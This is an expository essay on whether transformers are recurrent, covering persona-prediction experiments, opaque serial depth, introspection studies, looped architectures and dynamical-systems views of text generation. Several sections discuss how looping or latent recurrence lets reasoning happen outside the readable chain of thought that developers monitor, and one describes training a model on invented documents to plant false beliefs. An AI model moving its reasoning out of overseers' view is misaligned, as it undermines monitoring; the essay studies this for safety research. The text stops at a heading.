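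*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, tried to test whether the network predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say or simply is Qwen3. In the first case, the network should reproduce the character's mistakes even when it has learned the correct answer, whereas in the second it should use everything it has learned. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. They then asked the model questions on the subject, telling it in some tests that it was Qwen3 and in others that it was Claude.

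The model repeated most harmless errors, such as a mistake about which substances an enzyme needs, more often when told it was Qwen3, as a predictor should. It did this much less with harmful errors, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas can form. The researchers also taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in 2024. It declined to answer because of that date in 5% of cases when told it was Qwen3, 2% when told it was Claude and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3. Placing the documents in the context instead of training on them produced no false beliefs. The post concludes that the model behaves like a predictor to some extent but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

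This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the model predicts its persona. A model that is good at predicting a careful assistant might have it avoid dangerous claims, whatever the documents say about its beliefs. A reader of *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* also suggested that earlier training against false statements could have suppressed the effect, and that personality traits would make a cleaner test. The few traits the researchers tried give this some support. Given documents saying that Qwen3 often uses the name "Thorne", the model used the name more when told it was Qwen3. But "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 in the documents, which would produce the same results even if the model weren't predicting any persona.

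Researchers can also compare a role with a settled identity by looking inside the network. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. A model playing Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth, but the role changed the probes' readings very little, whether it came from a prompt or from training on examples. The readings shifted a great deal after the kind of training on narrow examples that produces broad misbehaviour, and somewhat after a method for training character. So training can change what a model represents as true as well as what it says, but it doesn't always.

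The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that a trained assistant is only a role. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports a debate in which he wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Lindsey, who helped develop the persona selection model, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realizes Kennedy. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the assistant as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In this account, the agent belongs to a single conversation and the memory that connects it, and is distinct from both the network and the computer the network runs on.

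*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies to Lindsey by considering what happens when a model acts. A simulated Kennedy cannot telephone his wife, but he can write Python, which the real Kennedy could not. An assistant that takes itself to be an AI finds the users, files and programs it expects. Reinforcement learning in which the model runs code and reads the results should therefore favour an accurate picture of itself over an arbitrary one. The post predicts that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it this way on programming tasks, they would struggle to keep it convinced. One commenter replied that a network could learn that it is a language model, able to produce many characters, and still write Kennedy's lines well. Testing the prediction would therefore require measuring more than what the character says about itself, perhaps with probes like those Sturgeon and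 colleagues used.

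## Whether a transformer that reads its own output is recurrent

A network's design fixes the routes that information can take from one token to the next, and training changes only the weights. The recurrent networks Karpathy trained in 2015 had a hidden state, a list of numbers carried from character to character. A transformer has no such list, and its forward pass only goes up through a fixed stack of layers. This leads to the objection that a transformer in a loop is only a feed-forward function that a program keeps calling, with only the words persisting between calls.

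Part of the disagreement is about what "recurrent" means. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) calls a network recurrent if it computes its current state from its own earlier states, and autoregressive if it uses only the tokens it has already produced. A looser definition requires only that the same rule is applied at each step, with the previous step's result as an input, which makes all autoregressive generation recurrent. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), which compares language models with animal brains, describes generation as recurrent from token to token and feed-forward within each pass. The choice of definition doesn't determine how much information passes between tokens, or how much further computation the network can do with it.

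### What passes between tokens

At each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that begins as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its results to this list and computes a key and a value from it. The key determines how much attention later tokens give to this one, and the value is what they receive from it. The KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

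Information can move up through the residual stream and across to later tokens through the keys and values, but it can't move down to lower layers. Layer 10 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 9, and only layer 10 uses them at later tokens. If the network reaches a conclusion at layer 30, layer 31 can use it at the next token, but layer 5 can't. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, 2020) call this a waste, since the network has already computed high-level results that would help its lower layers.

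Results from the top layers can re-enter at the bottom only through the sampled token. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits. Far more information can pass sideways, through the keys and values that each layer stores for later positions to read. Gemma 3 4B stores 136 kilobytes of them per token, or about 1.1 million bits, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

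However, counting bits understates what the token contributes. Under greedy decoding, the context determines the next token, so the token adds no information in Shannon's sense. But it still moves a result from the top of the network to the bottom, where the next pass can use all its layers to build on it.

### How many steps can follow one another

In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, an agent on a small grid receives 100 instructions, each to step forward, turn left or turn right, and the network has to predict where the agent ends up. A network that updates the position one instruction at a time computes each new position one layer higher than the last, so it soon runs out of layers. It can instead try to compute the combined effect of many instructions at once, but this is difficult because each instruction's effect depends on which way the agent is facing and whether it is at the edge.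 The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy.

A layer can generally use only the results of the layer below it, at the same token or earlier ones, so a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one rises one layer per step. Without feedback, a model with L layers can carry out at most L such steps in sequence, however long the context is. If the model writes tokens and reads them back, the chain returns to the bottom layer with each token, so n forward passes allow up to n × L steps. A 34-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 34,000 steps.

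The longer chain helps only if the tokens record the intermediate results. On a 10 by 10 grid, an agent's position and direction have 400 possible combinations, which can be encoded in fewer than 9 bits, so one token could hold them. A chess position would need several tokens. If the text leaves out a result, later passes have to work it out again from what is there.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the steps more finely. They treat adding or multiplying two numbers as one step, so adding up T numbers takes log₂ T steps if the network adds them in pairs. For one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, the longest chain has at most

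11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

steps, where T is the length of the context in tokens. With 131,072 tokens this comes to 11,662, and doubling the context would add only 20. They call this the opaque serial depth, meaning the longest chain that does not pass through anything a person can read. A transformer that has to carry out a longer chain must put some of the intermediate results into its text.

### What intermediate tokens make possible

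Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the number of intermediate tokens limits the problems a transformer can solve. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers, given an input of length n. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²)

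A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems it can solve within the given number of steps or amount of memory, up to a constant factor. The star means that the formula also ignores logarithmic factors. The left side of the formula means that t(n) tokens are enough for a transformer to imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine. The right side limits how much more it could compute with that many tokens.

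| Intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of very shallow parallel circuits |
| About log n | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All those that a finite automaton can solve, and possibly some harder ones |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves to a new one after each input symbol, as the agent on the grid does after each instruction. A transformer can imitate any finite automaton on inputs of any length if it generates one intermediate token per input symbol. Without intermediate tokens, there are some automata it can't imitate on inputs of every length, assuming the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most complexity theorists believe.

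In the proof, each generated token records one step of the Turing machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the relevant position on its tape. Merrill and Sabharwal describe such a token as "a kind of recurrent state". The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention, a modified normalisation step and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The upper limits hold without the assumptions about attention and normalisation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, adds that a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can imitate any Turing machine.

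Reading its own text gives a transformer much of the computational power that a recurrent network gets from its hidden state. The text may still be a poor record of how the network reached each word, but the keys and values can hold some of the information it leaves out.

### Whether a redundant cache can carry anything

Janus later argued that people who deny language models any access to their earlier internal states have overlooked the sideways route. At every layer, a new token can draw on what the network computed at earlier tokens, through values that are nearly as rich as the residual stream itself. Information can also take many different paths. If it has to rise n layers and move m tokens to the right, it can do so in

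(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

ways. For ten layers and ten tokens, that is 184,756 paths, and the number soon becomes astronomical. Janus concluded that a model could in principle examine what it was doing when it wrote an earlier word, while leaving open how far real models do so.

The usual reply is that the cache only saves time. The program could delete it after every token, run the whole text through the network again and get the same keys and values. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens under greedy decoding, once with the cache and once without it. The tokens were identical in every case, though running without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

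Qasim and colleagues also propose saving memory by keeping one list of numbers per token and computing the keys and values from it when needed. They say a single list can serve every layer, but their equations use a different list at each layer. Their method also failed on Gemma 3 4B, in which most layers attend only to recent tokens. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Neither problem affects the main result, since rerunning the whole text worked for Gemma too.

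The cache is therefore redundant, but it still carries information forward. A theorem is redundant in the same sense, because it follows from the axioms, but citing it saves a reader from having to prove it again. Likewise, layer 20 at a new token can start from the results of 19 layers of computation at each earlier token. There would not be enough layers left to redo that computation at the new token. Without a cache, the program recomputes the earlier keys and values from the text, and layer 20 uses them in the same way.

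Because of this redundancy, the cache can't preserve a choice that the text leaves open, such as the secret word in Baldelli and colleagues' games of Hangman.

All 184,756 paths in Janus's example rise through the same ten layers, so their number doesn't show that the network can carry out longer chains of reasoning. Many paths let the network combine information in many ways at once, but only the sampled token can return a result to the bottom layer for another L layers of computation.

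### Whether models prepare for later tokens

If models use the sideways route, the network should sometimes compute things at one token that are useful only later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching. It calls the alternative breadcrumbs, meaning that the information that best predicts the next token may also be useful for later ones. To separate the two, the paper compares normally trained models with "myopic" ones, whose training removes the incentive to prepare anything at one token for the sake of another. If the normally trained model does much better, it must have been preparing for later tokens. GPT-2 showed little sign of this, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

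*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted a linear formula to predict a token up to five places ahead from the activity of Gemma 2. The formula relied less on features that the network had learned for the sake of later tokens than on features that help with the next token, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But a linear formula can miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form, and most ordinary text can be written without planning a specific word in advance.

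How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and on finding paths through graphs. In the languages, where nearby symbols mostly determine what comes next, the models' activity before the first output token contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding, where an early wrong turn can make the goal unreachable, it also contained information about much later tokens.

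Rhyming verse requires similar preparation, because a line has to lead up to its last word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found activity representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Because this intervention changed the later text, it is stronger evidence of planning than a correlation. The experiment shows that a model can plan a word several tokens ahead, but not how often it does so in prose.

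### Whether models can report on earlier activity

Introspection experiments also test the sideways route. In 2025, Lindsey reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. But if the added concept is cats, the model may also write about cats, and it could then infer the addition from its own text.

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, removed this possibility by fixing the text in advance. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a conversation with a prewritten reply. While the network processed it, they pushed the activity in layers 21 to 42 towards one of nine concepts, such as cats or death. They then stopped pushing, added a question about whether the model had noticed an injected thought, and wrote the opening of its answer. Finally, they measured the probability that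 the next token was "yes". The words were the same with and without the injection, and the model had no chance to reason in writing, so only the stored keys and values could make a difference.

The effect depended heavily on what else was in the prompt:

| Extra text in the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Filler text of the same length as the explanation | 0.8% | 4.8% |
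| An explanation of how transformers could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| A poetic text about attention | 46.9% | 30.2% |

With the poetic text, the injection made a "yes" less likely, so the answers alone don't reliably show what the model can detect. A better test is whether the model can pick the injected concept from a shuffled list. A perfect score on nine concepts would be 3.17 bits, and vgel and colleagues measured 1.36. That score comes from the internal layer where the model did best, and they had chosen the concepts partly because the model detected them well. The model named "programming" correctly 92% of the time but almost never named "cats" or "bread". According to vgel and colleagues, a 2026 study by Lederman and Mahowald found that open models often detect an injection without knowing what it is, and tend to guess common words such as "apple".

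In the experiment, two identical texts led to different predictions, which contradicts the claim that only text affects later predictions. The predictions differed because the injection made the cache differ from what the text alone would produce. If the program had deleted the cache and rerun the conversation without the injection, the difference would have disappeared. In normal use, the network has access to its earlier activity, but the same network could recompute all of that activity from the text.

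### Designs with recurrence built in

Several designs let results from higher layers reach lower layers without going through a token. Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer combines the results of all its layers at each token into one list, which every layer can attend to at later tokens. It solved the grid task with 100% accuracy. On a task that required following 100 simple programming statements involving three variables, it scored 99.1%, compared with 33.7% for a standard transformer with four layers and only 47.4% for one with eight.

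The drawback is slower training, because each token needs the finished results of the one before, so the program can't process a document in parallel. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, reduce this slowdown by passing on the output of one high layer and approximating the recurrence in training. They run the whole text once, then recompute half of the tokens using the results of the first run, and then the other half. This roughly doubles the computation per training token and makes generation 9% slower. Models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters predicted text better than standard ones trained with the same total computation. But training links only a few consecutive tokens this way, so the improvement doesn't show that these models carry out long chains of hidden reasoning.

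*The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. Each layer computes the keys and values for later tokens from its own output instead of the output of the layer below. With 300 million parameters, a six-layer version had a loss of 2.860, compared with 2.917 for a standard six-layer model and 2.892 for a standard model with 24 thinner layers.

Looped transformers repeat their layers before producing each token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe the basic version as

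hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

where F is a block of layers and hᵣ is the network's activity after r passes through it. This is recurrence in depth, since the same rule acts on its own result, but it adds no new route between tokens. In one experiment that Le and colleagues review, a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for a model with 24 different layers. It was worse at predicting text, however, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40.

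The designs differ greatly in how long a chain of steps they allow without putting anything into the text. With L layers and n tokens, the approximate limits are:

| Design | Longest chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L |
| Looped transformer with R passes | R × L |
| Recurrent Transformer | L + n |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | up to L × n |
| Feedback Transformer | L × n |

### Reports about OpenAI's Astra

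In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, the technique was looping, and OpenAI used it for part of the network. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quoted Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Companies check models for unwanted behaviour partly by reading their written reasoning, which becomes less informative if more of the reasoning happens inside the network.

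OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying, more specifically, that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4's".

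If that is accurate, Astra can carry out at most about twice as many hidden steps per token as GPT-4. Written reasoning provides a much larger increase, since 1,000 tokens allow a chain 1,000 times as long as one pass. The limit would also mean that Astra can't be passing hidden results from token to token throughout a long text, as the Feedback Transformer does. But the statement comes from the company and doesn't specify which layers repeat, or how often.

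The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka considers the alarm exaggerated. Raschka's example is Nanbeige 4.2, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model and nearly doubles the computation, but adds no weights to store. Looping doesn't prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps to solve a problem, but an ordinary model with more layers may too.

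Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The limits in the table suggest that the kind of recurrence matters more than whether a model has any. Adding loops multiplies the number of hidden steps by a fixed amount, while passing activity directly between tokens lets that number grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report each model's longest hidden chain, which can be calculated from the design before training. They expect this chain to grow slowly if companies keep scaling standard transformers.

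### Recurrence and theories of consciousness

Recurrence also matters in some theories of consciousness, and *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* discusses three. Recurrent processing theory holds that local feedback within the brain is enough for experience. Global workspace theories describe a sudden, self-amplifying surge of activity that makes information available throughout the brain. Integrated information theory relates consciousness to a system's internal cause-and-effect structure. A sampled token is a much narrower feedback path than the connections in a brain, and the theories may differ on whether it counts as the relevant kind of recurrence.

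Behaviour can't show whether a system is recurrent, because for any recurrent network there is a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* therefore measured how much of each change in a system's internal activity came from its own previous state and how much from outside input. The previous state had more influence in recordings from the brains of rats and monkeys, while the input had more influence in five language models. However, the result for the language models depended on how many dimensions the researchers used to describe the input.

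## Whether the growing text is the state of a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and anyone who knows both can work out its later motion without knowing how it got there. A language model can recompute all its earlier activity from the text, so the text is the obvious candidate for its state.

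### Generation as a Markov chain

Farid takes the state after n tokens to be the whole context sₙ. The program draws a token from the model's probabilities p( · | sₙ) and adds it to sₙ to form the next state, sₙ₊₁. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the future depends only on the present state. Earlier states add no information here because each one is the beginning of the present state. Changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens changes p but not this structure. A rollout is therefore the path of a random process, not a draw from a single next-token distribution, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

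### Whether the description is empty

In the discussion of *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a reader suggested treating the text as the state and the model as learned rules for how the text changes. Greenblatt answered that any random process becomes a Markov chain if its whole history counts as the state. For example, share prices would become one if the state were the full price record. The Markov property is interesting when a small state makes the past unnecessary, as it does for the pendulum, but here the state consists of all the text so far.

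Greenblatt is right about the mathematics, but a language model's text differs from a price record. For someone who knows the model's weights and settings, no information beyond the text so far would help predict what comes next, except the random numbers used in sampling. By contrast, someone who knew a company's secret plans could predict its share price better than the price record alone allows, and someone who knew a letter writer's memories could predict the rest of the letter better than its first page alone allows. Anyone can also restart the model from any text, including one that nobody has written.

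The growing text can be the full state of the system, but it isn't in every setup. If a chat system deletes the model's private reasoning after each turn, the visible conversation is not the full state the model had when it replied. If researchers alter the stored keys and values, two identical texts can lead to different predictions. Even when the text is the full state, we can't predict from this fact alone what the model will write. The reader who made the suggestion mostly agreed, and replied that the interesting structure comes from imitating training texts that have it.

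### A window of fixed length

Another reader in the same discussion noted that a model reads only a limited number of tokens, about 4,000 in their example. If the program drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one, the state stops growing. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use this limit to treat a model as a Markov chain with finitely many states, roughly Tᴷ for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K. In the terms of *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026), the model is an autoregressive process whose order is the length of the window, whereas Shannon's strings built from pairs of letters have order one.

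For small windows, this tells us a good deal. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the conditions under which such a chain settles into fixed long-run frequencies: every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Suppose "sun" follows "sun" with probability 0.8 and follows "rain" with probability 0.4. The long-run share p of "sun" satisfies

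p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p)

so p is 2/3, whatever the first word was. The influence of the first word shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each step and is about 0.0001 after ten.

A language model that samples from its full vocabulary also meets these conditions, because every token always has a nonzero probability. Its output must therefore stop depending on the prompt in the long run. But the prompt stays in a 4,000-token window for thousands of steps, it can affect the output for far longer through the text it led to, and most replies end well before the window is full. Top-p sampling can also break the first condition, because the model can get stuck in a repetition loop that it has no chance of leaving.

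*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a model with a fixed window must eventually repeat itself under greedy decoding, and presents this as the cause of repetition loops. But the proof, like the similar argument about paraphrase loops, allows enormously long cycles. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 4,000 tokens, the limit on a cycle's length has more than 18,000 digits, so the proof doesn't explain why GPT-2 repeats passages about a sentence long. The reader who brought up the window also thought the resulting chain was still very uninteresting.

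### Loops in a state that never recurs

If the program keeps the whole text, the state gets longer at every step and can never return to an earlier value. Farid concedes that the usual results about long-run frequencies then don't apply directly, and that "loop" and "attractor" can only describe a projection of the state onto recent tokens, which ignores the older text.

This concession creates a problem, because a projection of a Markov chain need not be a Markov chain. In a GPT-2 repetition loop, the most recent tokens can be the same in the second cycle and the twentieth, although the model is far less likely to leave the loop in the twentieth. Someone who saw only those tokens could not tell the two cycles apart.

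Adding the number of copies to the description largely solves this. The repeated passage and the count together form a coarse-grained state, a few quantities that summarize a much larger state, as temperature and pressure summarize the molecules in a gas. If the tendency to keep repeating levels off after many copies, the count stops mattering, and the projected loop behaves much more like an ordinary attractor. Few other patterns in text are this simple, and nobody knows which quantities would summarize a conversation or a story in the same way.

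### Tokens, situations and characters

In 2023, a proposal on LessWrong called semiotic physics tried to turn janus's analogy with physics into mathematics. It referred to individual tokens as states. One critic objected that a token is much too small to be a state. A frame of a film might count as a state of the scene, and perhaps a sentence of a story might too, but a pixel or a word does not.

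The formal definition avoids this objection by using the whole context, but the critic's examples raise a harder problem. In a record of coin tosses, the latest token is enough to describe the current state. In a list of the digits of pi, the latest digit is nearly useless, but a reader who has recognised pi needs only the position reached so far, not the entire sequence as the critic thought. The useful summary is short in both cases, but what it must contain depends on the source.

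The critic also imagined a story about a princess whose dress the text never describes. Her world presumably includes a colour for the dress, so the text is at most a partial description of that world's state. One reply is to treat the state as a belief state, which spreads probability over the possible colours until the text specifies one. The critic accepted something like this but asked what happens when the story has called the dress blue and the user then calls it red. A simulation of one consistent world couldn't accommodate that sentence, but a predictor of documents can, because authors make mistakes and characters change clothes, and the belief state shifts towards those explanations. The reply therefore works only if the belief state covers how the document was produced as well as what is true in the story.

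In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, the reader who had suggested treating the text as the state conceded that characters aren't part of that state either, but features that someone infers from the text. Janus's essay is largely about such characters and their worlds, so a defence that treats only the text as the state leaves out much of the essay's subject.

The same is true of many useful quantities in science. A list of molecules and their velocities has no entry for temperature, but physicists use temperature because it predicts what the gas will do. A character could be useful for the same reason. "An impatient doctor" is a useful part of the description if it predicts the next page better than the topic, the style and the last few sentences do, and is otherwise only a convenient name.

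### Summaries that predict the continuation

A useful state would therefore have to compress the past and still predict the continuation, and do so better than a simpler description. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for such a summary. They made a large table with a row for each of many opening texts and columns for possible continuations. Each entry is the model's logit for a token that might come next after the opening and part of a continuation. They then asked how well short lists of numbers could reproduce the table:

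log p(f | h) ≈ φ(h) · ψ(f)

Here h is the opening, f is the continuation, φ(h) is a list of numbers that depends only on the opening, and ψ(f) is a list that depends only on the continuation. If the formula holds, φ(h) contains everything about the opening that matters for what follows. The minimum number of entries in φ(h) is the rank of the table.

The approximation worked well for a wide range of models. For OLMo-7b, the error fell steadily as the lists grew from 5 to 500 numbers, and this pattern stayed nearly the same in larger tables. The pattern was absent at the start of training but appeared early on. Golowich and colleagues also used the approximation to generate text. They expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and ran the model only on those. The combined predictions gave a coherent continuation of the original prompt. These predictions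 were closer to the model's own than those of several baselines, including copies of the model saved partway through training.

A model whose table has an exactly low rank is equivalent to a small recurrent system:

xₙ₊₁ = A(yₙ₊₁) xₙ

logits = B xₙ

Unlike the growing text, the state x is a list of fixed length, and each new token selects a table A to multiply it by. Real models fit this description only approximately. The error keeps falling smoothly as the list gets longer, so it doesn't identify a length at which the summary is complete.

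The result also limits how well beliefs over a few hidden states can describe a language model. In the sun-and-rain example, the probability of any continuation is a mixture of what sources A and B would write, so the belief in A completely summarizes the text so far for predicting what follows. More generally, the table of probabilities for a hidden Markov model with d hidden states has rank at most d. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that the probability tables of modern language models are not close to low rank, although their logit tables are.

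The difference matters when a model copies text. Suppose a text lists 20 random yes-or-no answers and then repeats them. Keeping a separate belief for every possible list would take 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, but a summary that sets the logits needs only 20, one for each answer. Beliefs about a few hidden states are therefore a good summary for the simple processes in the experiments on small transformers, but not for everything a large model can do with a text.

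### A proposed test for attractors

Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to tell whether a model in some mode, such as apologising, is in an attractor or is merely continuing an apologetic text. One would measure the smallest push on the network's activity that brings the model into the mode, Rᵢₙ, and the smallest that gets it out, Rₒᵤₜ. Their ratio is the asymmetry coefficient:

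A = Rₒᵤₜ / Rᵢₙ

Kelly expects a ratio of about 1 if the model only responds to its context. Feedback from the model's own text could raise the ratio, but the exit should then be gradual. If the model is in an attractor, leaving should be harder than entering, and the model should resist small pushes before switching abruptly.

The sun-and-rain predictor does all of this without an attractor. Bayes' rule alone makes a high probability of source A harder to reverse than to reach, and makes the reversal abrupt. From even odds, two "suns" raise the probability of A to 0.94. After 16 "suns" and 4 "rains", the odds on A are about 17 million to one. If an experimenter then adds one "rain" after another, the probability of A is still above 0.99 after eight of them. It falls to 0.94 after ten, 0.50 after twelve and 0.06 after fourteen.

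Kelly gives most weight to another sign, that resistance should depend on how the model reached the mode even when the contexts match. If the contexts match token for token, the same model gives the same probabilities, so the route can't matter unless someone has altered the model's stored activity. If the contexts are only similar, differences in the text could explain the result. Nobody has run the test, and Kelly accepts that simpler accounts should be preferred if it fails to distinguish between the accounts.

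### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Much of the mathematics of dynamical systems needs a state of fixed size that can change by tiny amounts. Text grows, and nobody can change a word by a millionth. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids both problems by replacing the sampled token with an average of all possible tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

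xₙ₊₁ = Σ pᵢ(xₙ) eᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i. If the model gives "dog" 0.5, "nurse" 0.3 and "draught" 0.2, the next input is a blend of the three in those proportions. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by this one blended token. In the smallest model, the state is always a list of 896 numbers, and nothing in the loop is random.

Jones varied the temperature and a constant push on the network's activity, usually towards philosophical subjects. At certain settings the loop goes through a bifurcation, a change in the kind of behaviour it settles into. The output repeats "is it" at some settings, and at others a blank line followed by "The existence", which is a cycle of three steps. As the push changes, this cycle doubles to 6 steps, then 12, 24 and so on, until no cycle remains. The gaps between doublings shrink by a factor that reached 4.6688, close to the constant of 4.6692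 that the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in much simpler systems.

Past that point the loop can be chaotic, which means that two almost identical states move apart exponentially while staying within the same bounded region:

dₙ ≈ d₀ × exp(λn)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. If λ is 0.30, a difference of one millionth grows to full size in about 46 steps, and if it is 0.88, in about 16. Jones found numerical evidence of chaos at some settings in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the smallest model, Jones also proved that three of the repeating cycles exist and attract nearby states, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error.

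These results are possible because the loop has a derivative, which measures how much a small change in the input changes the next one:

derivative = (1/T) × C × J

J is the response of the network's final activity to its input. C measures how spread out the likely tokens' embeddings are, so it is large when several dissimilar tokens are likely. At a very high temperature, the factor 1/T shrinks all differences. At a very low temperature, one token usually has almost all the probability, so C is close to zero. In four long sweeps without a push, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

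Jones doesn't claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic. Some of the cycles depend on the blending. The "is it" loop occurs because the model reads a mixture of two competing continuations at each step, and greedy decoding never produced it at any push strength tested. At one setting, the most likely tokens repeated a seven-token cycle exactly, while the probabilities behind them never repeated. In this loop the text is not the state, because it leaves out the probabilities that determine what happens next.

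Jones also tested set-ups closer to normal use. When a model with 7 billion parameters could read its last 8 or 16 blended tokens, chaos appeared at more than four-fifths of the temperatures tested, up from a third. Randomness disrupted the finer structure. Near one bifurcation, the loop stayed in almost periodic motion for an average of 120 steps at a time when Jones used the exact probabilities. This fell to 10.5 steps when Jones averaged 64 sampled tokens instead, and such stretches became rare with single samples.

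Jones directly tested whether chaos affects ordinary answers and found no effect. Across 4,000 multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which the blended loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared when Jones controlled for problem difficulty. The bifurcations are most relevant to systems that feed back blended tokens, such as the reasoning method Soft Thinking, although the context grows in those systems too.

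### Chaos in written reasoning

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, stayed closer to normal generation. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model a prompt, changed the prompt's embeddings very slightly, and generated text from both versions with greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the difference in the network's activity sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two runs quickly diverged.

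This is strong sensitivity to small changes, but it doesn't follow the exponential law above. Jaca and colleagues found that the curve fitted poorly and that the jumps prevented a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, so they used the number of tokens before the first difference instead. Later divergence is unsurprising, since a model that has read "nurse" should continue differently from one that has read "dog".

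They also limited how far back the model could attend. With very short windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often never diverged, because the model had filled the window with identical tokens by the time the altered prompt left it. With long windows, the texts diverged again, but after a delay. The result depends on how much text the model can still read, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that the network's activity at one token is not an adequate state.

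In ordinary sampling, random token choices make two rollouts diverge long before a tiny change in the embeddings is likely to. Jaca and colleagues found a regular structure in the last layer, but it broke down at a temperature of 0.6. Their results apply best to greedy decoding, where rounding errors can decide a near-tie between two tokens and so change the rest of an answer. Testing for the same sensitivity in sampled text would require using the same random numbers in both runs.

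### Measurements of the wrong thing

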